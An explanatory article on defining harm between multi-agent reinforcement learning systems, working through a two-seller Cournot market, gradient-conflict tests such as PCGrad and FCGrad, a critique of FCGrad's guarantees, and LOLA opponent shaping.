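# Defining harm between AI systems that learn together

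## Learning systems that share an environment

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several AI systems learn by trial and error in the same environment. Familiar examples are pricing algorithms in online shops and automated traders in financial markets. Each system adjusts its behaviour to get more reward, and its reward depends partly on what the others do. When one system learns something useful, another can get less reward. Whether that counts as harm depends on the definition, and researchers have proposed quite a few.

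Within AI safety, the question can be traced fairly clearly to a 2018 review by Everitt and colleagues of research on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, report that the review listed how to measure social harm among several learning agents as an open problem. As a partial answer, they propose market mechanisms that charge an agent for the damage its actions do to others. Setting such a charge requires first deciding which losses count and what baseline to measure them against.

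### From one learner to several

A single reinforcement learner repeatedly observes the state of its environment and takes an action. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number that scores the outcome. The learner's policy is the rule it uses to choose actions from what it observes. In many current systems the policy is a neural network whose weights are the policy's parameters, written θ. Changing the parameters changes the policy.

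A reward can come long after the actions that led to it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) gives the example of chess, where a program receives +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, and only when the game is over. A system that aimed only for the next reward would learn little from that, so a learning system's objective is to raise its value, V, the total reward it can expect from following its policy, usually with some discount on rewards in the distant future.

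Many systems raise V by gradient steps. The gradient lists how fast V rises as each parameter increases, and it points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The system moves its parameters a short way in that direction, recalculates the gradient and repeats. It rarely has a formula for V, so it estimates the gradient from experience by acting with a little randomness and shifting its policy towards the actions that brought higher rewards. Each step raises V as long as the step is small, the estimate is good and the environment stays the same.

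That last condition fails when other systems are learning too. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, write the value of system 1 as V_1(θ_1, θ_2), a function of both systems' parameters. The reason is a short causal chain. The parameters θ_2 fix system 2's policy, the policy produces system 2's actions, and those actions affect the states and rewards that system 1 meets. What Foerster and colleagues call a naive learner ignores the chain and takes the step

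θ_1 ← θ_1 + δ · ∇_θ1 V_1(θ_1, θ_2)

where δ is the step size and ∇_θ1 V_1 is system 1's own gradient, the direction in which its own parameters should move to raise its own value fastest. System 2 does the same with its own value. Each treats the other as a fixed part of the scenery, and each is wrong about that after a single step.

An update by system 2 can change how much system 1's present policy earns, and it can also change which policy would earn system 1 the most. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate the second effect with rock-paper-scissors. If one player always plays rock, the other should always play paper, but this stops being the best policy as soon as the first player learns to play differently. Researchers call this the moving-target problem.

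The usual formal setting is the Markov game, or stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. A Markov game has a set of states, and in each state all the systems choose actions at the same time. Each system's reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the combined actions. *A review of cooperation in multi-agent learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by their rewards. In a cooperative game, every system receives the same reward, so no system can gain at another's expense. In a competitive game, the rewards sum to zero, so with two players one's gain is the other's loss. Definitions of harm are most needed in the remaining, mixed-motive games, where the systems' interests partly coincide and partly conflict.

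Game theorists usually predict that such games will end in a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies from which no system can raise its value by changing only its own policy. A Nash equilibrium can be a poor outcome for every system. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, two players do better if both cooperate than if both defect, but each is tempted to defect. When Foerster and colleagues trained pairs of naive learners on this game, the learners mostly ended up defecting.

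### Setbacks, wrongs and intentions

In everyday speech, "harm" implies a good deal of blame, but the formal definitions need a sense of the word that doesn't. The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg provides most of one in *Harm and Self-Interest*. On the account he uses there, a person is harmed when someone thwarts one of their interests, and they have an interest in something when they stand to gain or lose by how it turns out. Wanting something is not enough to give a person an interest in it. A football fan who hasn't bet on a game may badly want their team to win, but a defeat doesn't harm them in Feinberg's sense because they had nothing at stake.

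Feinberg's account carries over to learning systems fairly well. A system's value rises or falls with what others do, so its objective can count as the interest and a setback to that objective as the harm. As with the football fan, losing something that the reward function leaves out is no setback to the system, even if an onlooker regrets it. The account fits less well in one respect, because Feinberg had in mind people with stakes in their health, their money or a book they hope to finish, and he held that only human beings can invade an interest. It is doubtful that a pricing program has interests of that kind, though the firm that runs it certainly does.

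Feinberg later gave a stricter analysis, which Perry (2003) describes and criticizes in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. Under this analysis, A harms B only if A acts, the act is faulty (intended to hurt, negligent or reckless), it has no excuse or justification, it adversely affects B's interests, and it violates one of B's rights. Perry argues that harm requires only the act and the adverse effect. Fault and violated rights may well determine whether A deserves blame or owes damages, he says, but B has been harmed either way. One of his reasons is that strict liability in tort law makes people pay for some damage they caused without fault, and a definition of harm that required fault would dismiss this approach without an argument.

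Setback, wrong and intention can therefore be distinguished quite clearly in learning systems. A setback is a fall in V_2, which anyone with access to the numbers can calculate. Whether the fall wrongs anybody depends on rights and justifications, which gradients don't contain. The naive learner's update includes V_1 but not V_2, so system 1 can halve system 2's value without intending to. Perry counts only some setbacks to interests as harms. The formal definitions don't make this distinction, because they are based only on setbacks to an objective.

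Identifying a setback also requires a baseline, the situation with which one compares an outcome to decide whether it harmed someone. Perry discusses Feinberg's example of a contestant who is wrongfully detained on her way to a beauty pageant that she would have won, along with a million dollars. She is no worse off than she was that morning, but much worse off than she would have been had she not been detained. Feinberg chose the second comparison as the test of harm, and Perry defends the first. The formal definitions also use different baselines.

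### A market with two sellers

A very small market is enough to try the definitions on. Two firms sell the same product, and a learning system runs each of them. Seller 1 brings a quantity q1 to market, seller 2 brings q2, and the price settles at 1 − q1 − q2. Production costs nothing, so profit is output times price:

V_1 = q1(1 − q1 − q2) and V_2 = q2(1 − q1 − q2).

Economists call this a Cournot duopoly. Shi and Zhang (2020) point out in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Cournot Games* that some electricity markets work roughly this way, with generators choosing how much power to produce and total supply setting the price. As a Markov game, it has a single state that never changes. Each seller's policy is one number, its output, so θ_1 is q1 and θ_2 is q2.

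Suppose first that the sellers choose outputs that maximize their combined profit. If they produce Q in total, that profit is Q(1 − Q), which peaks at 1/4 when Q = 1/2. At the joint-profit point, they split this output evenly, so each produces 1/4 and earns 1/8.

Two naive learners will not stay at the joint-profit point. Seller 1's own gradient, 1 − 2·q1 − q2, equals 1/4 there, so its next step is to produce more. A little extra output sells at a price of about 1/2, but it also lowers the price of the quarter-unit that seller 1 was already selling, which cancels half of the gain. The price of seller 2's quarter-unit falls as well, but V_1 does not include that loss. Osborne, in *The theory of the firm and industry equilibrium*, adds that a seller who breaks away from the joint-profit point must gain less than its rival loses, because total profit was already at its maximum.

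Seller 2 has the same gradient and takes the same step. When both outputs equal q, each seller's own gradient is 1 − 3q, which stays positive until q reaches 1/3. With a step size of 0.1, both outputs rise from 0.25 to 0.275 in the first round and to 0.2925 in the second, and every round closes 30% of the remaining distance to 1/3. The outputs also converge to 1/3 if they start unequal, because the gap between them shrinks by 10% a round.

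At (1/3, 1/3) both gradients are zero and the learning stops. This is the market's only Nash equilibrium. If seller 2 produces 1/3, seller 1's profit is q1(2/3 − q1), which is highest when seller 1 also produces 1/3. The price is now 1/3 and each seller earns 1/9, which is 1/72, or about 11%, less than at the start. Yet each step a seller took would have raised its profit if the other had kept its output fixed.

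Osborne uses the same market with larger numbers: the price is 120 − Q and the cost is 30 per unit. Each firm makes 22.5 units and earns a profit of 1,012.5 under the joint-profit agreement, compared with 30 units and 900 at the equilibrium. Dividing the outputs by 90 and the profits by 90 squared gives the figures above.

How closely real learning algorithms follow this path depends on the algorithm, and the case is strong for gradient learners. Shi and Zhang proved that sellers who learn by policy gradient, with only their own profits as feedback, converge on the Nash equilibrium exponentially fast from any starting point, provided that the price is linear in output or there are only two sellers. They also assume, as Osborne does, that costs rise with output. Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026), in *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, studied sellers whose model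 of the market has no competitors in it. Each seller fits its model to past prices and its own past outputs, and treats the effects of its rivals' actions as random noise. The model is wrong, but its fitted parameters absorb the rivals' combined influence, so each seller ends up responding to the others about as well as if it knew of them. Chu and colleagues proved that, given a stability condition, the sellers reach the Nash equilibrium of the fully informed market. In simulations without a globally stable equilibrium, learning could cycle instead. A seller that doesn't know its rivals exist cannot intend to hurt them, but its learning can still lower their profits.

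Other learners behave differently, the best known being Q-learners. A Q-learner keeps a running estimate of how much each action will earn in each state, and mostly picks the action with the highest estimate. According to *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), earlier experiments with Q-learners ended in collusion whether firms set prices or quantities. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) compares Q-learners in a price-setting duopoly with two "no-regret" algorithms, which in the long run do almost as well as the best single action would have done. The Q-learners settled on collusive prices, while the no-regret algorithms went to the competitive equilibrium. *Institutional AI* (2026), reviewing earlier work on Q-learners that set prices, notes that how stable the high prices are depends on timing and on what the sellers can observe.

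Memory is probably part of the explanation. A seller that can see what its rival did last period can learn to retaliate, and the prospect of retaliation can hold both at the joint-profit point. A seller whose whole policy is one number cannot retaliate. *Institutional AI* cites another explanation for some of the results, that the algorithms explored too little to discover that undercutting pays. Either way, simple gradient learners slide from 1/8 to 1/9, but not every pair of sellers should be expected to do the same.

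Producing more than a rival would like is ordinary competition, so the slide sets both sellers back without either doing wrong. The law in many countries, including Canada according to Osborne, forbids sellers to agree on the point where both do best, largely to protect buyers. Such an agreement may therefore be wrong even though it sets neither seller back.

Seller 2 earned 1/8 before the learning and 1/9 after it, but both sellers changed their outputs along the way, so seller 2's own changes also affected its earnings. Maisonhaute and colleagues describe the same difficulty for the learner itself, which cannot easily tell whether a change in its reward came from its own actions or its neighbours'. Any definition of harm between learning systems has to address this difficulty and, in this case, establish whether seller 1 harmed seller 2 and what outcome to compare against.

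## Harm as a conflict between gradients

One test of whether a system's learning harms another system is whether a single learning step lowers the other's value. For small steps, the result depends on the angle between two gradients. Researchers first developed this test for training one network on several competing tasks, and later adapted it to systems with separate networks.

### Several tasks in one network

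In multi-task learning, engineers train one network on several tasks at once, hoping that what it learns for one will help with the others. Each task has a loss, a number that training should lower, and each loss has its own gradient with respect to the shared parameters. A step that lowers the loss on one task can raise the loss on another.

*Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defined transfer and interference between two training examples using the inner product of their gradients, which is found by multiplying the gradients coordinate by coordinate and adding up the results. If the inner product is positive, learning one example also improves the network on the other, which is transfer. If it is negative, meaning the gradients point more than 90 degrees apart, learning one example partly undoes what the network learned from the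 other, which is interference.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, built a training method on this test and called it PCGrad, for "projecting conflicting gradients". Suppose two tasks have the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −2). Their inner product is 1 − 2 = −1, so they conflict. PCGrad removes from each gradient the part that points against the other, using the rule

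g_1 ← g_1 − (⟨g_1, g_2⟩ / ‖g_2‖²) · g_2

and the same rule with the tasks swapped. This leaves (1.2, 0.6) and (1.5, −1.5), each at right angles to the other task's original gradient. The network then follows their sum, (2.7, −0.9), instead of the plain sum, (2, −1). Gradients that don't conflict stay as they are. With more tasks, PCGrad projects each gradient against all the others in random order. It makes only one pass, as *A Unified Framework for Gradient Aggregation in Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) notes, and with three or more tasks a later projection can bring back a conflict that an earlier one removed.

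Yu and colleagues attributed the harm to a combination of three conditions, which they called the "tragic triad": the gradients conflict, one is much larger than the other, and the losses curve sharply. They did not consider conflict harmful by itself, since the sum of the gradients is still the right direction for lowering the total loss. When all three conditions hold, the larger gradient dominates the step, and the curvature makes the step help the dominant task less, and hurt the other more, than the gradients predict. On multi-task reinforcement learning problems, PCGrad improved results by more than 30 percentage points.

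Later studies found that conflict between gradients is a poor guide to the results of training. *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023) counted conflicting pairs of gradients in every epoch and found that conflict did not correlate well with final performance. *ForkMerge* (2023), which studied how auxiliary tasks affect a target task, also found no strong correlation, and the damage to the target task was sometimes worse when the gradients agreed closely. One suggested explanation is that a conflicting gradient raises the training loss but also keeps the network from overfitting. In *Feedback Control for Multi-Objective Graph Self-Supervision*, Grover, Vasiloudis and colleagues (2026) trained networks on graph data by picking one task at random for each block of steps, without trying to reconcile the gradients. On a clustering test, this approach ranked above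 every method that blended the tasks at each step.

Conflict is also much more common in some settings than in others. *PiKE* (2025) reports that it is common in vision models and small language models but rare in large-scale language-model training, where the gradients of different tasks mostly agree or are close to perpendicular. In *CORD*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a language-model agent to shop on a simulated website, using both task rewards and imitation of a teacher. The gradients from the rewards and the imitation conflicted in 48.2% of logged batches. Researchers still use the test as a warning signal during training. For example, in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) track how often a robot's objectives conflict and make its training more cautious when they do.

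### When each system has its own parameters

Tasks that share fewer weights have less potential to interfere with each other, according to the 2018 paper on transfer and interference. Two pricing systems at different firms share no weights, but each can still affect the other's rewards.

The multi-task test doesn't apply directly here because the gradients ∇_θ1 V_1 and ∇_θ2 V_2 belong to different sets of parameters, possibly of different sizes, so their inner product may not be defined. Some multi-agent methods avoid the problem by running all the agents on one network. *HyperMARL* (2024) measures conflict between such agents by the angle between their gradients on the shared parameters, which is the multi-task test with agents in place of tasks.

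For systems with separate parameters, the useful comparison is between the effects of one system's parameters on two different values. Suppose system i changes its parameters by a small amount Δθ_i while every other system stays as it is. To first order, system j's value changes by

ΔV_j ≈ ⟨Δθ_i, ∇_θi V_j⟩.

The vector ∇_θi V_j is the cross-gradient, which describes how V_j responds to each of system i's parameters. A naive learner with step size δ makes the change Δθ_i = δ · ∇_θi V_i. Substituting this gives

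ΔV_j ≈ δ · ⟨∇_θi V_i, ∇_θi V_j⟩.

Since δ is positive, the sign of the inner product determines whether V_j rises or falls. When the product is negative, system i's own gradient conflicts with its cross-gradient, and its learning step lowers V_j. The approximation omits terms in δ² and any effect on what system j can learn afterwards.

The baseline in this test is that system i skips its step and no other system takes one. Harm can also go in only one direction, since system 1 can help system 2 while system 2 harms system 1. In the multi-task test it derives from, conflict between two tasks in one network is always mutual.

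### The gradients in the market

In the two-seller market, seller 1's own gradient is 1 − 2·q1 − q2. Its cross-gradient is −q2, because each extra unit seller 1 sells lowers the price of everything seller 2 sells. At the joint-profit point, where both outputs are 1/4, the own gradient is 1/4, the cross-gradient is −1/4 and their product is −1/16.

With a step size of 0.1, seller 1 raises its output by 0.025. The formula predicts that seller 2 will lose 0.1 × 1/16 = 0.00625. The prediction is exact here because V_2 is linear in q1, and seller 2's profit falls from 0.125 to 0.11875. Seller 1 gains 0.005625.

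If both sellers take the step, each ends up with 0.12375, a loss of 0.00125. Seller 2's loss is the sum of a loss of 0.00625 from seller 1's step, a gain of 0.005625 from its own step, and a loss of 0.000625 that arises only because both steps happened together. The first-order test leaves out this last loss, which is small here and shrinks with the square of the step size.

The table follows the two sellers as they learn, and adds a point beyond the equilibrium.

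| Output of each seller | Own gradient | Cross-gradient | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 (joint-profit point) | 0.25 | −0.25 | −0.0625 |
| 0.275 (after one round) | 0.175 | −0.275 | −0.0481 |
| 0.2925 (after two rounds) | 0.1225 | −0.2925 | −0.0358 |
| 1/3 (Nash equilibrium) | 0 | −1/3 | 0 |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 | +0.08 |

The product shrinks to zero as the sellers approach equilibrium, although the cross-gradient grows. At equilibrium, neither seller has anything left to learn, so neither's learning harms the other any further. Yet each could still help the other at little loss to itself. If seller 1 cut its output by 0.01, it would lose 0.0001 and seller 2 would gain about 0.0033.

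The gradient test therefore detects harm only while a system is learning. Once a system has finished learning to exploit its neighbours, its gradient is zero, so the test detects no conflict, however badly the neighbours are doing.

Learning can also help a rival. When both sellers' outputs are 0.4, each is producing more than is most profitable for it, so each cuts back, which benefits the other. When outputs differ, the result can depend on whose learning is tested. With q1 = 0.5 and q2 = 0.1, seller 1's learning helps seller 2 (a gradient product of +0.01), but seller 2's learning harms seller 1 (−0.15).

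### Conflict with the average

Testing every pair of systems takes a lot of computation when there are many. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (Kim and Sycara, 2025) introduces FCGrad, which instead compares each agent with the group, using the average of all the agents' values, V_avg. An agent is in conflict when its own gradient has a negative inner product with the gradient of V_avg, both taken with respect to that agent's parameters.

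This is a more lenient test than the pairwise one, because the average includes the agent's own value. With N agents,

⟨∇_θi V_i, ∇_θi V_avg⟩ = (1/N) · (‖∇_θi V_i‖² + the sum of ⟨∇_θi V_i, ∇_θi V_j⟩ over all the other agents j).

The squared term is never negative, so an agent can harm the others up to a point before FCGrad's test detects a conflict. At the joint-profit point in the market, the squared term is 1/16 and the other term is −1/16. They cancel, so FCGrad's test detects no conflict, although the pairwise test shows that each seller is about to harm the other.

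An FCGrad agent's update depends on whether its own gradient conflicts with the collective gradient and how its own value compares with the average. Without a conflict, the agent follows a weighted mix of the two gradients, with weight β on the collective one. With a conflict, an agent whose value is at or below the average projects its own gradient to be at right angles to the collective gradient, as in PCGrad, and follows only the result. An agent whose value is above the average instead projects the collective gradient to be at right angles to its own and follows that. The rule favours whichever objective is currently lower.

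Kim and Sycara tested FCGrad on three games, which they altered to give some agents a head start:

- **Unfair Coins** has two agents, green and red. Picking up any coin earns 1 point, but taking a coin of the other agent's colour costs that agent 2 points. The coins are green 15 times out of 16.
- **Cleanup** has four agents, who earn points by collecting apples. The apples stop growing if too much waste builds up, and cleaning it earns nothing. Two agents start near the orchard and two near the waste.
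- **Harvest** also has four agents collecting apples, which regrow more slowly where few are left nearby. Two agents start close to the apples.

Kim and Sycara compared FCGrad with six other methods, running each with four random seeds. Agents in the "collective" baseline trained on the average reward, and those in the "individual" baseline trained on their own reward. Inequity aversion subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward when the agent earns more or less than others. "Weighted" is FCGrad without the conflict test, so its agents always mix their own gradient with the collective one. The remaining two were PCGrad, applied to the same two gradients, and altruistic gradient adjustment (AgA), an earlier multi-agent method.

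FCGrad gave the worst-off agent a higher return than the other methods did in all three games. In Cleanup, its average return was about the same as that of collective training, but the agents shared it much more evenly. Under collective training, one agent took most of the apples while another spent its time cleaning. In Coins, individual training left the green agent worse off than the red one despite the green agent's many coins, possibly because the red agent kept taking them.

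Kim and Sycara also report two measures of equality. When all agents earn the same, the Gini coefficient is 0 and Jain's index is 1.

| Method | Gini: Coins | Gini: Cleanup | Gini: Harvest | Jain: Coins | Jain: Cleanup | Jain: Harvest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FCGrad | 0.010 | 0.223 | 0.093 | 0.999 | 0.835 | 0.959 |
| PCGrad | 0.039 | 0.469 | 0.101 | 0.994 | 0.572 | 0.965 |
| Weighted | 0.048 | 0.266 | 0.146 | 0.991 | 0.801 | 0.928 |
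| Inequity aversion | 0.122 | 0.536 | 0.087 | 0.942 | 0.497 | 0.973 |
| AgA | 0.238 | 0.331 | 0.123 | 0.749 | 0.723 | 0.948 |
| Collective | 0.474 | 0.558 | 0.182 | 0.526 | 0.432 | 0.882 |
| Individual | 0.509 | 0.522 | 0.136 | 0.498 | 0.515 | 0.936 |

FCGrad is the fairest method in Coins and Cleanup. In Harvest, inequity aversion is fairer on both indices, and PCGrad also scores higher than FCGrad on Jain's index. The gaps in Harvest are small, and the table doesn't show how much the results varied between seeds, so the order there is uncertain. Inequity aversion also earned low returns in that game, and agents can have equal returns because they are all doing badly.

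The comparison with "weighted" shows how much the conflict test contributes. In Coins, mixing in the collective gradient lowers the Gini coefficient from 0.509 to 0.048, and adding the conflict test lowers it further to 0.010. Cleanup follows a similar pattern. In Harvest, mixing alone produces slightly less equal results than individual training, so the improvement comes entirely from handling conflicts.

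AgA has no conflict test. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Individual and Collective Objectives in Multi-Agent Cooperation*, work with losses, which the agents try to lower, and replace the usual gradient with

ξ_c + λ · (ξ + H_c · ξ_c).

In this formula, ξ_c is the gradient of the collective loss, ξ contains each agent's own gradient, and H_c is the matrix of second derivatives of the collective loss, which describes how that loss curves. The sign of λ can change from step to step. Li and colleagues choose it so that, near a resting point of the collective objective, the extra term pulls the agents toward the point if it is stable and pushes them away if it isn't.

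In a two-player public goods game where the best possible combined payoff is 3, AgA averaged 2.90 over 50 runs, compared with 2.32 for agents following their own gradients. Each AgA step took about 2.7 times as long, but AgA needed only about a third as many steps. In a StarCraft II battle with ten units on its side, AgA won 92.64% of games, 23.61 percentage points more than the next best method.

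The two papers report different levels of fairness for AgA. Li and colleagues measured equality as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, and their best settings scored 0.988 in Harvest and 0.959 in Cleanup, each with three seeds. Those correspond to Gini coefficients of 0.012 and 0.041, far below the 0.123 and 0.331 that Kim and Sycara found. The difference probably comes mostly from the set-ups. Li and colleagues used five agents without the built-in head starts, and their collective loss included a term that directly rewards equality.

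The two methods also differ in the two-seller market. With equal outputs and small steps, AgA moves both sellers to the output that maximizes joint profit, 1/4, whether they start above or below it. FCGrad stops them anywhere between 1/4 and 1/3. In that range, a seller's own gradient points up and the collective gradient points down. Each seller has only one parameter, so the gradients are exactly opposed and projecting one against the other gives zero.

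### Whether FCGrad's guarantee holds

Kim and Sycara prove that an FCGrad update lowers neither the agent's own value nor the average if the step is small enough. If this held for every agent at once, it would nearly guarantee harmless learning.

The proof that the higher objective doesn't fall has a gap even for a single agent. When the gradients conflict, the projected gradient is at right angles to the gradient of the higher objective, so a step along it has no first-order effect on that objective. The step still has a second-order effect, which can be negative however small the step.

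A game with two agents shows the problem. Agent 1 has parameters x and y, and agent 2 stays fixed. Let V_1 = y − x and V_2 = 3x − y − 2y², so that the average is x − y². At x = y = 0, agent 1's own gradient is (−1, 1) and the collective gradient is (1, 0). Their inner product is −1, so they conflict. Both values equal the average, so agent 1 projects its own gradient and gets (0, 1). A step of any size t > 0 in that direction raises V_1 by t and lowers the average by t². For example, a step of 0.1 raises V_1 by 0.1 and lowers the average by 0.01.

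A drop of t² is tiny when t is small, but agent 2's loss is much larger, with V_2 falling by 0.12 in the same step. With two agents, such a loss is unavoidable whenever the poorer agent resolves a conflict. If its update raises its own value and keeps the average constant to first order, the other agent must lose as much as it gains. FCGrad is meant to work this way because it is designed to promote equality, but "no conflict with the average" therefore permits updates that reduce the better-off agent's value.

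A more serious problem is that the theorem covers only one agent's update with the other agents fixed. When all the agents learn together, an agent's value also depends on what the others do in the same round. The theorem therefore doesn't support Kim and Sycara's claim that because every agent uses FCGrad, all the individual values improve along with the average.

The market provides a counterexample. Suppose seller 1 produces 0.1 and seller 2 produces 0.3, so the price is 0.6 and the profits are 0.06 and 0.18. The gradient of average profit is 0.1 with respect to either output, and the sellers' own gradients are 0.5 and 0.3. Because these are all positive, FCGrad finds no conflict and mixes the gradients. With β = 0.5, which Kim and Sycara used for Coins, and a step size of 0.1, the outputs rise to 0.13 and 0.32. The price drops to 0.55 and the profits become 0.0715 and 0.176. Average profit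 rises from 0.12 to 0.12375, but seller 2 earns less. A smaller step would still reduce seller 2's profit, because the loss is a first-order effect. The pairwise test, applied to seller 1's update, would have detected the conflict, since the product is 0.5 × (−0.3) = −0.15.

A second theorem states that each agent's value converges to the average if conflicts keep recurring. Kim and Sycara acknowledge that they may not recur in practice, but the theorem can fail even when they do. The proof assumes that a projected gradient never shrinks to zero, which is false when two gradients are exactly opposed. For example, if the sellers produce 0.2 and 0.35, both are in conflict and both projected gradients are zero, so the sellers keep producing those amounts, with unequal profits of 0.09 and 0.1575.

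The experiments still show that FCGrad agents share rewards fairly evenly. But the experiments didn't measure whether one agent's updates lowered another's value.

### The choice of units

Another objection, which also applies to the pairwise test, is that an inner product depends on the parameterization, which engineers choose for convenience.

If the earlier gradients (1, 1) and (1, −2) are now system i's own gradient and its cross-gradient, their dot product is −1, so system i's learning harms system j. Suppose the first parameter is then recorded as half its old number, so that a change of 1 in the new number equals a change of 2 in the old one. The policies, rewards and values do not change, but both derivatives with respect to the first parameter double, and the gradients become (2, 1) and (2, −2). Their dot product is 4 − 2 = 2, so by the same measure system i's learning now benefits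 system j.

The underlying mathematics is well known. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (2018) explains that a function has no gradient until one chooses an inner product for the parameter space. The usual list of derivatives is the gradient only for the ordinary inner product, which treats a unit of one parameter as equivalent to a unit of any other. This isn't a problem for two sellers setting outputs, because each has a single parameter, and changing its units multiplies the product of the gradients by a positive number, which can't change the sign. In a neural network with millions of weights, changing the units of some weights relative to others can change the sign.

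The best reply is to test the update that the system actually makes. The two versions of system i follow different gradients, so they take different steps. In the old units, the first version moves along (1, 1). The second moves along (2, 1) in the new units, which is (4, 1) in the old ones. The second version's step changes V_j in proportion to 4 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 2 in the old units and 2 × 2 + 1 × (−2) = 2 in the new ones, so both calculations give the same answer. The second version helps system j because more of its step goes towards raising the parameter that benefits both systems.

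The quantity to measure is Δθ_i · ∇_θi V_j, the inner product of the actual change in system i's parameters and the cross-gradient. Changing the parameters' units scales the two factors inversely, so their product stays the same. *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026) uses the corresponding formula for tasks in one network, where interference depends on the update direction, regardless of the rule that produced it.

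The distinction matters in practice because few systems follow their raw gradients. Most use an optimizer, such as Adam, that rescales each parameter's gradient separately and adds momentum from earlier steps. The rescaling works like a change of units during training. *MAdam* (2026) shows that it can reverse the sign of the inner product, and constructs a two-task example in which Adam's update raises a loss that the original direction would have lowered. *Gradient-Update Mismatch* (2026) describes the same failure in networks trained on physics equations, where a method such as PCGrad produces a direction without conflicts and the optimizer then turns it into an update with conflicts. Momentum can also make an update conflict with the current gradient of the loss it should lower. *Cautious Conflict-Free Inverse Gradient Methods* (2026) calls this a temporal conflict and addresses it by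 dropping the parts of an update whose signs disagree with the current gradient.

Yu, Wang and colleagues' own method protects one objective's gradient by projecting the other. They guarantee this only for the combined gradient before it reaches the optimizer, and warn that momentum, rescaling and weight decay can all break the guarantee afterwards. The same warning applies to FCGrad. Kim and Sycara trained their agents with Adam, so even a correct theorem about the projected gradient would not have covered the updates their agents made.

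Measuring the effect of actual updates takes more information than a system normally has. It requires knowing how V_j responds to θ_i, and so access to both system j's rewards and system i's parameters. With this information, one can add up the effects over a whole training run, which partly separates one system's influence from another's.

In the market, the two sellers raise their outputs from 1/4 to 1/3 in very small, equal steps. When both produce q, a small increase dq in seller 1's output changes seller 2's profit by −q · dq, which adds up to −7/288 over the whole path. Seller 2's own increases change its profit by (1 − 3q) · dq, which adds up to +3/288. The total is −4/288, or −1/72, which matches the drop in seller 2's profit from 1/8 to 1/9. By this measure, seller 1's learning harmed seller 2 by 7/288, nearly twice seller 2's net loss.

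## Harm to another system's learning

A system that is still learning has two things to lose: what its present policy earns, and what its next learning steps would add. The first-order test covers only the present policy. To separate the two losses, suppose that system i settles on θ_i and that system j then takes one naive step of size η. To first order, the step raises V_j by η times the squared length of system j's own gradient, so system j ends up with about

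V_j + η · ‖∇_θj V_j‖².

Differentiating this with respect to θ_i gives the effect of system i's parameters on the total:

∇_θi V_j + 2η · (∇_θi∇_θj V_j) · ∇_θj V_j.

The first term, the cross-gradient, is the effect on what system j's present policy earns. The second is the effect on what system j gains from its step. This second term contains a matrix of mixed second derivatives, which describe how system j's gradient changes as θ_i changes.

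In the two-seller market at the joint-profit point, with η = 0.1, the cross-gradient is −0.25. Seller 2's own gradient is 0.25, and each extra unit from seller 1 lowers it by 1, so the second term is 2 × 0.1 × (−1) × 0.25 = −0.05. About a sixth of the total harm is therefore to seller 2's learning. If seller 1 first raises its output to 0.275, seller 2 gains 0.0046 from its next step instead of 0.0056.

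The second term is easy to misread because it measures how much a learner has left to gain, which can increase when the learner's position gets worse. When both outputs are 0.4, the cross-gradient is −0.4 but the second term is +0.04. Seller 2 is already producing too much, and extra output from seller 1 makes that mistake larger, so seller 2's next step improves its profit faster.

A single step also can't show where learning will end up. In the market, a brief push by seller 1 has no lasting effect, since both outputs return to 1/3. In a game with several resting points, a similar push could determine which one the learner reaches. A better measure for such games compares system j's average value over many updates with and without system i's influence. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses an average of this kind as a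 training objective, covering an agent's first 10, 25, 50 and 100 updates.

### Steering another system's updates

Some systems influence other learners on purpose. In opponent shaping, a system predicts how another will update its policy and acts so as to steer that update. The method that introduced the idea is Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA, from Foerster and colleagues. A LOLA learner maximizes the value it will have after the other system's next step, V_1(θ_1, θ_2 + Δθ_2). To first order this is

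V_1(θ_1, θ_2) + Δθ_2 · ∇_θ2 V_1, with Δθ_2 = η · ∇_θ2 V_2.

System 1's parameters affect the added product in two ways, by changing system 2's step and by changing how much that step matters to system 1. Foerster and colleagues keep only the effect on system 2's step, which gives the rule

θ_1 ← θ_1 + δ · ∇_θ1 V_1 + δη · (∇_θ1∇_θ2 V_2) · ∇_θ2 V_1.

The last term contains the same second derivatives as the learning term above, but multiplied by ∇_θ2 V_1, the direction of change in system 2's parameters that increases V_1 fastest. Shaping helps system 2 learn if its own gradient already points in that direction, and holds it back if its gradient points the opposite way.

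In the market, the two directions are opposed below the equilibrium because seller 2 wants to expand and seller 1 wants seller 2 to shrink. The extra term is δη · q1, so a LOLA seller produces more than a naive one, which makes expansion less attractive to its rival. The table shows where the sellers settle if LOLA assumes η = 0.5, which is just large enough to take a naive rival to its most profitable output in one step.

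| Learning rules | Outputs | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both naive | 1/3 and 1/3 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| Seller 1 uses LOLA | 1/2 and 1/4 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Both use LOLA | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

A seller earns more with LOLA whichever learning rule its rival uses. But when both use it, both earn less than two naive sellers do, so the choice of learning rule is itself a prisoner's dilemma.

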